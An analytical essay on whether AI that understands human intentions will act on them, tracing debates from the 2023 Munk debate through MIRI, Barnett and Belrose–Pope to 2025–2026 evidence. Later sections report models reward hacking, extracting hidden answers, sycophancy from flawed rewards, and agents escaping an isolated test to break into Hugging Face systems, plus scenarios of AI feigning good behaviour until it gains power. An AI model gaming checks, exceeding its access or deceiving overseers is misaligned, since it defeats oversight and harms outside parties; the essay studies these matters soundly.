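
On stage LeCun proposed what he called objective-driven AI, which would act only to satisfy the objectives and safety constraints engineers gave it. He said they could also hardwire emotions such as empathy. He expected them to start with a machine about as intelligent as a mouse and make sure it behaved properly before building a cleverer one. In his opening statement, before LeCun spoke, Tegmark had criticised a tweet by LeCun about making AI safe through repeated refinement. Tegmark thought this might work for weaker technologies but not for anything as powerful as superhuman intelligence.

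LeCun's plan is attractive because people can survive the mistakes of a machine as intelligent as a mouse. But the early stages have to reveal the faults that would matter later. Good behaviour from a machine too simple to deceive its testers is weak evidence that a successor capable of deceiving them will also behave well.

Bengio told LeCun that offering solutions at all "means that there is a problem that needs to be fixed", according to *Munk Debate on AI*, a short essay on the event.

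Byrnes lists five ways in which the speakers talked past each other, and this exchange illustrates one of them. Fires rarely spread through modern cities because fire brigades and building codes prevent it. An outside observer can reasonably say that the spread of fire is not much of a problem, but the fire chief has to treat it as an extremely serious one, or it would soon become one. Similarly, LeCun was saying that there was no existential risk because engineers would deal with it, while Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to acknowledge the risk so that engineers would deal with it. Byrnes did not consider this a major source of confusion, but it matters a good deal for the designer version, since the engineers in LeCun's argument are competent partly because they take the danger seriously.

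The remaining disagreement is technical and concerns whether LeCun's design would work. Byrnes thinks it would produce human-level machines that pursue their own interests with callous disregard for people. He argues that if LeCun came to agree, LeCun would also have to give up his answer about malicious users, because good people can't defend themselves with powerful, well-behaved AI if nobody knows how to make it.

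The speakers also disagreed about how much risk the motion required. *Munk Debate on AI* quotes Tegmark as saying "We're just arguing that the risk is not zero percent" and LeCun as calling the risk "negligible", and both statements can be true. If any chance above zero is enough to carry the motion, the charge can defeat it only by showing that the catastrophe is impossible, not just very implausible. One speaker against the motion, apparently Mitchell, conceded that she could not call the probability zero.

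When Tegmark said "just", he was defending a lower threshold for the motion without abandoning his larger claim about humanity being wiped out, since von Wendt puts Tegmark's estimate above 10 per cent. The wording may still look like a motte-and-bailey because he had opened with the larger claim. Von Wendt at first credited Bengio with an estimate of 10 to 50 per cent for existential catastrophe. Bengio corrected him in the comments, explaining that the figure was for the arrival of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop, most of whom knew little about AI safety.

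### Can LeCun and Mitchell both be right?

LeCun and Mitchell both rejected the motion, but they disagreed about when powerful AI would arrive. According to von Wendt, LeCun thought superintelligence was possible in the foreseeable future, though important elements were still missing, and Mitchell did not. Someone could still accept both Mitchell's forecast that such a machine is a long way off and LeCun's argument that engineers will make it safe, since LeCun's argument doesn't depend on the forecast being right.

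LeCun and Mitchell gave incompatible accounts of what would make the machine safe. LeCun accepted that a language model with human-level intelligence, if anyone could make one, would be unsafe. Mitchell's argument rules out a machine that is cleverer than people in every way but dangerous because it misreads their wishes, so she would presumably say that LeCun's unsafe model was not really intelligent. LeCun wanted to hardwire objectives and empathy into the machine, but Mitchell had written in 2019 that nobody would be able to insert objectives into a generally intelligent mind. If she was right, his safeguards could not be installed. LeCun also held that safety takes decades of arduous engineering, which would mean that a machine's intelligence is not enough to guarantee it.

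Mitchell relied more on her forecast than on the fallacy. Byrnes counts this reliance on a forecast as another of the five confusions, because the motion set no date. If astronomers found a giant meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123, he writes, nobody would object to calling it an existential threat. He agrees with Mitchell that language models are a dead end, but he doesn't think anyone should be 99 per cent sure that human-level AI is more than thirty years away, or that it is less. A long delay would give people time to prepare, but they still wouldn't know whether the machine would act on what they meant.

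### The vote

At the start, 67 per cent of the audience supported the motion and 33 per cent opposed it. When asked whether they might change their minds during the debate, 92 per cent said yes, which Griffiths thought might be a record for the series.

The voting system then failed. Griffiths asked for a show of hands but could not see a clear winner, so he called it a draw for the time being and promised to email ticket buyers a ballot within twenty-four hours. Von Wendt counted the hands visible in the video among the people sitting behind the stage and got almost a tie. He first saw a result at the end of the video, which gave 61 per cent for the motion and 39 against. A commenter on his essay later reported that the organisers had updated their page to 64 and 36. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), the organisers' page, gives the swing as minus 3 per cent and declares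 the opponents of the motion the winners. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* puts the opponents' gain at 4 per cent, and the difference may be due to rounding.

LeCun and Mitchell won because their support rose by more percentage points, although nearly two-thirds of the voters still disagreed with them. *Winning a Debate* explains that Intelligence Squared, another debating series, decides its winners the same way.

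Munk Debates (2023) announced on 28 June that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions. That does not follow from the vote totals, which give only the net change. If 36 people in every hundred had left the supporters and 33 had joined them, the final result would have been the same, but 69 people would have changed sides instead of three. To count how many people changed their opinions, the organisers would have to match each person's second vote to the first.

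It is also uncertain whether the debate moved the audience towards LeCun and Mitchell overall, because the second group of voters was not the same as the first. Someone who came on a friend's ticket may never have received the emailed ballot, and others may have ignored it. If nobody had changed sides, but 40 per cent of the motion's opponents and only 35 per cent of its supporters had replied, measured support would still have fallen from 67 to 64 per cent. Without knowing how many people voted, and which ones, nobody can distinguish a small change of opinion from a small difference in who answered.

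The ballot didn't record voters' reasons either. Von Wendt speculated that Mitchell's flat dismissal of the danger had made LeCun look moderate. That may be true, but the vote can't be used to test it. One reader who disputed von Wendt's essay thought LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points but still moved towards Bengio, mostly because he already knew and accepted the points on LeCun and Mitchell's side.

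## How the charge changed once language models could follow instructions, 2022–2025

A large language model is a program that learns from text to predict how a passage continues. By the end of 2022, developers were also training these models on people's ratings of their answers, and the public could use one that responded sensibly to ordinary requests. Until then, the machine version of the charge had been about hypothetical machines. According to *Value is complex and fragile*, an introduction to the risk argument from about a decade earlier, a mind that did not evolve with ours "won't share our common sense". Its example was a cake recipe, for which the list of things to leave out, beginning with squid, gamma radiation and Toyotas, is endless. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, could write a cake recipe that left all of these out without being given the list. Critics could now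 say that the misunderstanding people had feared had not appeared.

### Pinker and Aaronson, June 2022

Pinker restated the charge a few months before this evidence arrived, and he did not expect such evidence. Scott Aaronson, who was about to spend a year at OpenAI working on the theory of AI safety, published his exchange of essays with Pinker as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022). Most of the exchange concerned whether "general intelligence" means anything and whether larger versions of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, would lead to it.

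Pinker defined intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment", and added that "attain a goal" was shorthand for attaining several goals that trade off against one another. A machine that pursued one goal at the expense of everything else would not meet this definition, so the definition includes his answer to the cancer machine. But he also wrote that goals have to come from outside the system, which brings back the tension in his argument with Russell.

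In his closing reply to Aaronson, he mocked "the standard scenario", in which people give a future AI a "preposterously generic single goal" such as curing cancer and theorists fret about the "hilarious collateral damage". He thought the real dangers were as varied as AI systems. A system for replacing workers might cause mass unemployment, and a system for fooling people might help swindlers. He expected each danger to need its own policies and patches, as falls and fires do.

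Aaronson's own example of a superintelligence had no single goal. He imagined a simulation of Albert Einstein that thought a thousand times faster than the original, joined by similar copies of other great minds, and said they would soon be the main intellectual force on Earth. Pinker answered that brilliance isn't an all-purpose power. Einstein had thought that only a world government could save mankind, and Bertrand Russell had wanted the United States to threaten the Soviet Union with nuclear bombs unless it submitted to one. These examples show how uneven genius can be, but they also make it harder to call the risk scenarios self-refuting. If one of the century's best logicians could recommend that ultimatum, the idea of a powerful mind with a terrible plan isn't contradictory.

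Pinker also argued that GPT-3 was "not even set up to input or output intentions", and that this was why nobody used it to answer email or write legal briefs. Within a year people were using its successors for both. The machine version of the charge is that any AI capable of overpowering us would understand our intentions, so the models Pinker had underrated became the best evidence for one of its premises.

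### Barnett's argument from GPT-4

Matthew Barnett made the most careful attempt to use this evidence against the older risk writers in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He addressed it to Yudkowsky and two of his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger. Many people were already telling them that GPT-4 had refuted their views, and they were answering that the problem had never been getting an AI to understand human values, only getting it to care about them. Barnett thought this answer left something out. He distinguished three achievements:

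1. An AI understands what people value.
2. People have an explicit function they can consult, which judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would.
3. An AI tries to bring about the outcomes that this function ranks highly.

An AI that understands human values might lie about them or say nothing, so its understanding doesn't guarantee that people can get an accurate account of those values from it. Barnett agreed that MIRI's writers had never thought the problem was getting an AI to understand human values, and that they had always thought it would be hard to make an AI care about them. But he claimed that they had also expected getting an accurate account of human values to be hard, which they called the value identification problem, and that GPT-4 had come close to solving it.

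Barnett's evidence for the older view came mainly from MIRI's talks and writings of 2016 and 2017. In a 2016 talk, Yudkowsky explained why he expected alignment to be hard by telling a fable about programmers who give an AI a badly specified objective, with disastrous results. In a 2017 talk, Soares discussed the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's objective left out other things he cared about. Barnett used the 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* for a smaller point, about how well an AI would have to understand human values. In the essay, a man wants his mother out of a burning building but asks a wish-granting device only to move her further from its centre, so the device may throw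 her out. Yudkowsky commented that we value many things and that the full list of our judgements is finite but not small.

By contrast, Barnett wrote, GPT-4 generally gives reasonable answers to ethical questions and does what its users intend rather than what they literally say. He expected, and offered to bet, that people would soon be able to ask a model that handled both images and text whether an outcome was good, and use its answers as an adequate "human value function". He relied on his experience with the model rather than a measured error rate, but few of his opponents disputed his description of how GPT-4 behaved.

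In the discussion under his post, Barnett said that the third achievement still looked like the hard part. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values or that alignment was easy.

### Yudkowsky, Bensinger and Soares reply

Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people would approve of. He distinguished an AI's predictive model from its preferences. The complexity of human wishes mattered, he said, because the preferences had to contain all of it, and nobody had a reliable way of getting even something simple into them. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might need bearings but can't be built for other reasons.

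Barnett answered that Yudkowsky was attacking a claim that Barnett had explicitly disowned. He accepted another reader's summary of the dispute, in which Yudkowsky says that human values are too complex to get into an AI by luck, and Barnett replies that a programmer can now point to them very briefly by writing "call GPT and ask it what's good". One objection was that an instruction to phone a stranger and ask what is good would be just as brief, and nobody thinks that solves anything. A defender of Barnett called this a bad analogy because a person on the phone is slower than the AI and can't take in everything it is considering, whereas a language model inside the AI would have the same information and keep up with it.

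Bensinger expected understanding to come much more easily than caring because reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs, but not when it has the wrong preferences. He argued that the same faults of reasoning that lead an AI wrong about psychology will also lead it wrong about chemistry, while an AI that cares nothing for people can still be excellent at chemistry.

A commenter objected that developers choose what to reward in training, so they can punish bad conduct as reliably as false beliefs and make finer corrections for finer mistakes. Bensinger replied with the example of an AI trained to make as many diamonds as possible. The AI might come to want digits of pi instead, but believe that making diamonds is the best way to get them, perhaps because its programmers reward diamonds. It would then behave in training exactly like an AI that wants diamonds, so training could not separate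 the two. He is right about AIs that behave identically, but his example starts with an AI that already has a settled goal and understands its situation well. The commenter was describing how an AI would first acquire goals, when it would be making many small mistakes that developers could correct.

Another contributor to the discussion thought that better understanding might not help, because it makes every goal easier for training to reach, including the wrong ones. In an invented example, training favours goals that take fewer bits to specify, given what the system already knows, and each extra bit halves a goal's chances. Early on, "make people happy" takes 1,010 bits and "win people's approval" takes 1,000. Once the system knows a great deal about people, they take 30 and 20. Both are now far easier to specify, but winning approval is still about a thousand times (2¹⁰) as likely. This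 is a serious difficulty for the hope that understanding will turn into caring. How serious it is depends on what training favours, which nobody in the discussion had measured, and on whether the training examples include cases where making people happy and winning their approval require different actions.

Soares raised a different objection, about the quality of the function itself. He wrote that the hard part was finding concepts that are "robustly worth optimizing for", meaning that things would still go well if something very powerful pursued them as far as it could. Knowing to call an ambulance when your friend is in labour and your car has a flat tyre had never been the difficulty. He didn't think ordinary people could find such concepts directly either.

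Suppose a model judges plans correctly 9,999 times out of 10,000. Someone who asks it about a few dozen ordinary plans will probably never see a mistake. An optimiser that searches a million plans for the highest score will come across about a hundred misjudged ones. If the model rates even one disastrous plan above all the good ones, the optimiser picks that plan. A model can therefore be reliable enough to advise people but too unreliable to serve as the objective of a powerful optimiser.

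Barnett had anticipated a demand for better-than-human judgement and thought it unreasonable. The wish in the 2007 essay required only the judgements its user would have made, and Yudkowsky had since written that he was asking only for an AI that would not kill everyone, not for perfect alignment. Both points are fair, but they don't answer Soares. Even if people ask only for survival, an optimiser that searches hard enough for errors may find a fatal one. Pinker had already given Russell a better answer, that nobody has to build such an optimiser. GPT-4 wrote replies rather than searching a million futures and imposing the best one.

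### A retreat or a misreading?

The older texts support MIRI's writers on the most important point. Barnett himself quotes their technical agenda, which warns that a system able to work out what its developers intended will not pursue those goals unless they deliberately make it do so. The agenda also makes the comparison with contraception. The abstract of Soares's paper on value learning likewise warns that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them. Bensinger had published an essay called *The genie knows, but doesn't care* in 2013. All these texts came years before GPT-4, so nobody invented the distinction between knowing and caring to escape the evidence. The device in the 2007 essay doesn't take requests in English at all, so it cannot misread them. (The user matches on a photograph of his mother and cries "Get my mother out of the building!"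 only for luck.)

Yudkowsky nevertheless overstated his case when he said that MIRI was "always in every instance" talking about preferences. Barnett found a page on Arbital, a reference site Yudkowsky contributed to, about the search for a function that takes a physical description of the universe and returns its true value. It says such a function "probably solves the whole problem". Soares had written that extracting preferences safely from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Popular versions of the argument also described AIs as ignorant. The explanation given with the cake example is that an alien mind "wouldn't know what not to do".

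The cauldron example is the hardest case for MIRI's writers. Bensinger said it was meant to show that even a small task is hard to express as a ranking of possible worlds that a machine could safely maximise, and had never been about poor language skills. Soares makes this point in his talk, and Russell's argument about rankings works the same way. But a reader of the thread pointed out that developers were already training AI systems to do limited, low-impact tasks, and treating this as ordinary engineering. If the theory implied that they couldn't, he argued, something in it was wrong. He expected MIRI's writers to answer that the engineering would fail once machines could make plans people couldn't check. That answer may be right, but Soares's talk did not lead its audience to expect that machines would manage the cauldron task.

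Defenders of the risk argument had said that developers would have to fix a system's objective while it was too weak to understand human wishes. They were wrong about the timing, because language models understood requests quite well long before they could threaten anyone. Developers can use that understanding, a possibility the older stories left out. Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to be so good with language before it could match people at science in general. Barnett suspected that this was why they had thought specifying an objective would be so difficult. Yudkowsky counted the models' early understanding as a small point in favour of success, but thought the opacity of modern AI a much larger point against it.

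The common accusation that MIRI predicted AIs too stupid to understand us and then changed its story is therefore a misreading. Barnett's narrower complaint is largely fair, because MIRI's writers had treated two things as hard and were slow to acknowledge that one of them turned out to be easier than they had suggested. They shifted their emphasis but did not retreat from a bold claim to a safer one, since the claim they fell back on was the bolder of the two and they had made it from the start. Bensinger conceded that they should have been more explicit about inner alignment, the problem of getting an AI to adopt the objective its developers intend.

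A year later Barnett wrote that he had been careless with his language, and he restated his point more simply. He said that around 2015 many people worried that an AI would rigidly pursue a slightly flawed goal to its logical extreme, and that language models typically don't behave like that. This version of the argument no longer depends on what anyone meant in 2007. Vojta Kovařík, who sided with MIRI's writers, granted that current models do care about our preferences in some sense. He thought the problem was making powerful systems care robustly, even under much greater pressure to succeed. He said he would become more optimistic if developers could make models that users couldn't trick into ignoring their restrictions, without relying on separate filters.

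### Is AI easy to control?

In late 2023 Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope drew the optimistic conclusion that Barnett had avoided. Their essay *AI is easy to control* put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 per cent, which they called "a tail risk worth considering". Their case depends on developers being able to inspect every number inside a neural network, choose everything it learns from, and adjust it after every mistake. They argue that most people turn out tolerably well even though parents and governments have no comparable power over them.

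Belrose and Pope greatly improved the designer version of the charge. LeCun had asked why engineers would be so stupid as to leave out the brakes, and they described what those brakes were. Pope had earlier summed up the idea in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* with the advice "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions". One reader remarked that this assumes an AI's builders want it to behave well, which a terrorist would not.

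Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, welcomed the essay as serious argument but was much more pessimistic. He would have worried even if there were an easy technical solution, because careless people might not use it. He also objected that the essay's evidence came from language models. He expected the first really dangerous AI to learn in some other way, so he thought the good behaviour of language models was a poor guide to how it would act.

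Being able to read the numbers in a network is also of limited use. When a reader of Barnett's post argued that AI systems are "white boxes" because developers have complete access to their internals, another replied that people call them black boxes because nobody understands how those internals produce an answer. Belrose and Pope can respond that control doesn't require full understanding because developers can correct bad behaviour without it, but developers must first see the behaviour and recognise it as bad.

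The difficulty is that a model's behaviour can look good for the wrong reason. Suppose developers reward a model whenever somebody presses a thumbs-up button, and people press it only when they are happy with the answer. The model could come to value either people's happiness or the button press, and both would lead to the same answers in training. Developers could separate the two by setting up cases in which a flattering lie wins approval and then penalising the lie, as long as they can catch it. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, another reply, argues more generally that a system can learn human values without adopting them, and that control over systems weaker than people is limited evidence about control over stronger ones.

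Belrose and Pope's argument is persuasive for assistants whose mistakes people can spot, and it shows that the designers in the risk argument have far better tools than LeCun mentioned in 2019. It doesn't justify a figure as low as 1 per cent for machines that could hide their mistakes, unless the same tools would reveal that the machines were hiding them.

### The case from training

By September 2025, when Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the badly worded wish had almost disappeared from their argument. They argue that modern AI is grown rather than designed. In their account, engineers understand the process that adjusts the network but not the resulting mind, and training for one thing can produce a liking for another. For example, natural selection favoured human ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, and their descendants invented sweeteners that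 contain no energy.

This argument doesn't involve a misunderstood instruction, and the AI may know perfectly well what its developers wanted, so the machine version of the charge barely applies. The designer version still applies, because it is fair to ask why people who can watch and retrain a system would end up with one so far from what they intended.

Critics of the book raised this question by attacking its comparison with evolution. The philosopher William MacAskill reviewed the book, Bensinger replied, and MacAskill answered him. In *Max Harms's Shortform*, Harms disagreed with MacAskill's overall conclusion but agreed that the comparison is informative in some ways and of limited value. He wrote that the most basic difference is that evolution wasn't trying to do anything, which also limits the example of contraception.

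This objection weakens the book's confident title more than its underlying argument. How far a system's aims diverge from its developers' aims depends on whether the developers can find unwanted preferences before those preferences do much harm. Experiments in which models plainly know their developers' intentions and act against them are better evidence about this than anything in natural history.

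In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares also agree with critics such as LeCun, who had said that if a system turns out not to be safe, you just don't build it. But they doubt that companies racing one another will hold back without a ban. In their account, the builders need not be stupid, only unable to see what they have made and unwilling to be the only ones who stop.

### Failing small before failing big

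In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put the charge in practical terms. They argue that organisations hand over important decisions gradually, and only to systems that have proved reliable at less important ones. A machine that took orders too literally or lacked common sense would therefore fail long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Their example is a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would switch it off and redesign it.

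This argument is stronger than Pinker's or Mitchell's because it doesn't depend on what intelligence is. Even if a machine could be both brilliant and obtuse, as the risk argument supposes, it might never get the chance to do much damage. Engineers would only have to notice small failures and respond to them, not foresee every mistake. That part of LeCun's case survived his exchange with Russell. It works best against the examples of the cauldron and the cancer machine, because people would not let a system run a hospital after it had flooded a kitchen.

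The usual reply is that a system may behave well until it has power. A machine that understands its situation would see that stealing paperclips would get it switched off, so it would pay for them. If it had aims of its own, it might have a 1 per cent chance of achieving them by defying people now, and would be retrained if it failed. If it expected that chance to rise to 60 per cent once people trusted it with more power, it would do better to wait. Narayanan and Kapoor's tests filter out machines that lack common sense, so this machine would pass them all while it waited.

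It is harder to say whether training would produce such a machine. In the conversation *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, Scott Alexander imagined a five-year-old who tries to steal a cookie. The child could learn either "never steal" or "don't steal if you'll get caught". But five-year-olds are bad at judging when they'll get caught, so the second rule keeps failing, and the child settles on the first and never revises it. If AI systems learn the same way, they may learn to be honest while they are too clumsy to deceive anyone, and stay honest afterward. Yudkowsky replied, in an answer he himself called facile, that the Soviet Union had believed conditioning could produce a new kind of human being, and had failed because people have innate instincts.

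His example shows that reward and punishment can't always instill the character the trainer wants, though it is weak evidence about AI, since a network doesn't start with human instincts. Alexander's story also leaves out that developers keep training their systems as those systems become more capable. A system that got away with something at a later stage would learn the other rule.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, and treat it as an engineering problem to deal with during development and after release. People who think a superintelligence could defeat any test see it as much more than an engineering problem. Gradual deployment supports Narayanan and Kapoor's position, because the first systems to attempt deception will probably be bad at it, and developers will have a chance to study them. That chance is most useful if abilities grow slowly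 and companies don't assume a system has stopped deceiving just because they have stopped catching it.

### Hinton, LeCun and built-in care

In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun, told a conference in Las Vegas that developers should give AI something like maternal instincts. He had come to think that trying to keep a machine submissive would fail if it was more intelligent than people, because it would find ways around any restraint. The only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother, and this works because evolution made the mother care. He admitted he did not know how to build such care into a machine.

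LeCun replied on LinkedIn that Hinton was proposing a simplified version of what LeCun had recommended for years. LeCun argued that AI systems should have an architecture that lets them act only to complete the objectives people give them, within guardrails. He said the two most important guardrails would be empathy and submission to humans, along with many simpler ones, such as a rule against running people over. He compared these to the drives that evolution gave animals, including the drive to protect their young.

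Hinton and LeCun's views were closer than their reputations suggested. Neither expected a machine to care about people merely because it understood them, so both rejected the premise that the machine version of the charge most depends on. They differed over obedience. Hinton wanted a machine that would protect people even though it could escape their control, while LeCun wanted one that could not disobey. In Hinton's comparison, the machine is like a mother, who often overrules her baby for its own good, so his proposal could keep people alive and still leave them with little say over their own affairs. LeCun's would preserve their control if the guardrails held, but nobody had shown that such a design worked at human level.

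## What the behaviour of AI systems and their developers shows

Hinton and LeCun were arguing about designs that nobody had built, but the models that companies were already training and selling provide evidence about two premises of the charge. The first is that a system that understands an instruction will do what the person giving it intended. The second is that competent developers do not run powerful systems with bad objectives or missing safeguards.

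### Cheating with the rules in view

Reward hacking is scoring well on a training or test measure in a way its designers did not intend. The boat that circled for points was an early case. We can test the first premise on a language model that can explain an instruction, but not on the boat, because the program steering it had no concept of what its designers wanted.

In June 2025 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of reward hacking in leading models. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Joseph Rogero, 2026) reproduces its results for a task that apparently involved speeding up the training of other models. METR varied the prompt to see whether asking for honest work would reduce reward hacking.

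| What METR added to the prompt | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| A request to keep to approaches that the designer probably had in mind | 95% |
| A request not to cheat | 80% |
| A request not to reward hack, in those words | 70% |
| A statement that the work would help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease, with a request for no shortcuts | 70% |

All the percentages are multiples of five, which is what twenty runs per prompt would produce. If METR did use twenty, the gap between 80 and 95 per cent is three runs, too few to conclude that appealing to the designer's intentions made the cheating worse. But telling the model what people wanted didn't stop most of the cheating, as it should have if ignorance of their wishes had been the cause.

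The model might still not have recognised its methods as cheating. Reasoning models write out working notes, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. These notes are the best available evidence of whether a model recognises that it is cheating, though they are an imperfect guide to what it is doing. Rogero quotes notes from OpenAI models in training, including "We can circumvent verify to always return true." He also cites METR's finding that models sometimes ignore an instruction not to cheat while referring to it in their notes. In another benchmark, models gave an explicit rationale in 72 per cent of reward hacking episodes, and the benchmark's author thought that models often present such exploits as legitimate problem-solving. Some of the cheating may therefore be bad judgement about what the rules allow.

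An experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which Rogero also describes, comes closer to separating bad judgement from disregard. The researchers trained o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, on assumptions about what users and developers preferred and what the grading program preferred, then tested it where human instructions and the grader conflicted. The model strongly favoured the grader, and increasingly so as training progressed. The experiment tests almost directly the claim that a machine that knows what people want will act accordingly, and the result contradicts that claim.

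Rogero writes for MIRI, which has been on one side of this dispute for two decades, but most of his figures come from other organisations, including the companies that make the models.

### Eleven hours or two hundred and seventy

By June 2026, cheating was frequent enough to spoil measurements of a model's abilities. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR works this out by giving the model more than a hundred coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

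METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when cheating attempts were counted as failures, which is METR's usual practice. Counting those attempts as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these estimates a robust measurement.

An invented example shows why the estimate changes so much. Suppose that in 100 runs of day-long tasks, a model succeeds honestly in 40, cheats in 30 and fails in 30. Counting cheating as failure gives a success rate of 40 per cent, which puts the model's horizon below a day. Counting it as success gives 70 per cent and a horizon above a day. Excluding the cheating runs gives 40 out of 70, or 57 per cent, which also puts the horizon above a day but rests on less data.

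METR detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer, which is hard to explain as a misreading of the question. METR cautions that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often models cheat. The result is also a problem for LeCun's plan to make sure each machine behaves before building a smarter one, because the testers could not say how smart this one was.

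### How often models do what people mean

These are hard, automatically scored tests, and models behave much better in ordinary use. Rogero cites a study of real coding sessions by the research group Transluce, which looked for models that overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Both were common, but just under 2 per cent of the transcripts contained a flagrant or highly consequential case. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which AI agents, models that can take actions as well as answer questions, clearly acted against a user's intention. Of these, 25 involved both overreach and deception. The total is tiny for products with hundreds of millions of users, though a list of documented cases gives only a minimum.

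Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, of 141,006 test runs in which the company's model Claude could have reached the internet, six ended in unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems, or about one in 23,500. This rate covers only the worst outcome and excludes ordinary cheating.

Rogero also reports Anthropic's finding that training on human feedback removed bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Barnett's description of GPT-4 as doing what its users intend therefore still fits everyday requests, and Pinker's view does well as a prediction about the machines people choose to buy. But the exceptions occur mostly on difficult tasks where the system is scored, and a charge of contradiction holds only if there are no exceptions.

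The studies in Rogero's survey give mixed evidence on an objection critics can make, that today's models are not very intelligent and better ones will stop cheating. Cursor, which makes programming tools, found that more capable models generally cheated more, except among OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench, a test designed to elicit cheating, showed the same pattern except among Claude models. A third benchmark found less cheating from more capable models.

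### The update that flattered its users

The clearest test of the designer version came in April 2025. GPT-4o was then the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 24 April the company began releasing an update that made the model sycophantic. The model praised users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

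OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of how an update made a model more sycophantic. OpenAI trains its models by scoring their answers on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

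Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.1 higher than a flattering one, and the new signals score the flattering answer 0.3 higher. If one new signal has a weight of 0.15 and the main signal has the other 0.85, honesty gains 0.85 × 0.1 = 0.085 and flattery gains 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.045, so training favours honesty. A second new signal of the same weight would pass the same check alone. With both, the main signal's weight falls to 0.7, honesty gains 0.07 and flattery gains 0.09, and training now favours flattery. (The figures are invented, since OpenAI did not publish its weights.)

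OpenAI's tests didn't catch the update's sycophancy. The standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, though some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company's published rules for its models discouraged it. OpenAI went ahead because of the users' approval, and later called this "the wrong call". User approval was a poor check for sycophancy because a model that has learned to please people will score well on measures of how pleased they are.

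OpenAI's engineers were clearly competent, and they still gave a very widely used system a bad objective. But the speed of the correction supports LeCun. Staff saw the problem by Sunday 27 April, changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. The restoration took about a day, and the whole episode lasted roughly five days. LeCun and Russell's argument over Facebook's click-through objective had included no such dates, so nobody could judge how quickly the correction came.

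The rollback removed the update but did not fix the underlying fault. Experts told Fortune (2025) that fully dealing with sycophancy would need more substantial changes in how developers train models. A year later, another reward had an unintended effect. According to Rogero, OpenAI had wanted to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality, but its scoring happened to favour answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and several versions of the model began mentioning them excessively.

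### Tests that reached other people's systems

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, during a cybersecurity test, models had got out of an environment meant to be isolated from the internet and broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models did this without being told to, while looking for the test's answers.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies failures in both the objective and the safeguards. During training, a growing share of the runs had involved elaborate cheating, which training had reinforced. The test contained 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the models rarely gave up even on tasks that looked impossible. They discussed tasks with one another through a channel they were not supposed to have, and 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed were among those 198.

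OpenAI ran these tests without the protections on its public products or its monitoring of models' reasoning. It later calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. It also found that the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and software. LeCun had asked why anyone would be so stupid as to leave out the brakes, and in these tests OpenAI left out safeguards it already had.

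The models' conduct also resembled the combination that Pinker had called self-refuting. Most of the agents already had the correct answer, but they had read a public description of the test and concluded that the grader would also check how they had found the answer, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for days. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the highly skilled intrusion gained them nothing.

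The reasoning that OpenAI released in August indicates that at least some of the agents understood that they were out of bounds. In July, Fortune (2026) had suggested that the models might not even have considered their work cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But one agent noted that its task concerned the test target, "not external HF", and paused. It continued after another agent posted the word "GO", which it took as authorisation. Others looked at the same plans and refused, and one wrote "clearly unethical. We won't." These agents could all tell what was wrong with the attack but behaved differently, so understanding the limits did not guarantee that an agent would respect them.

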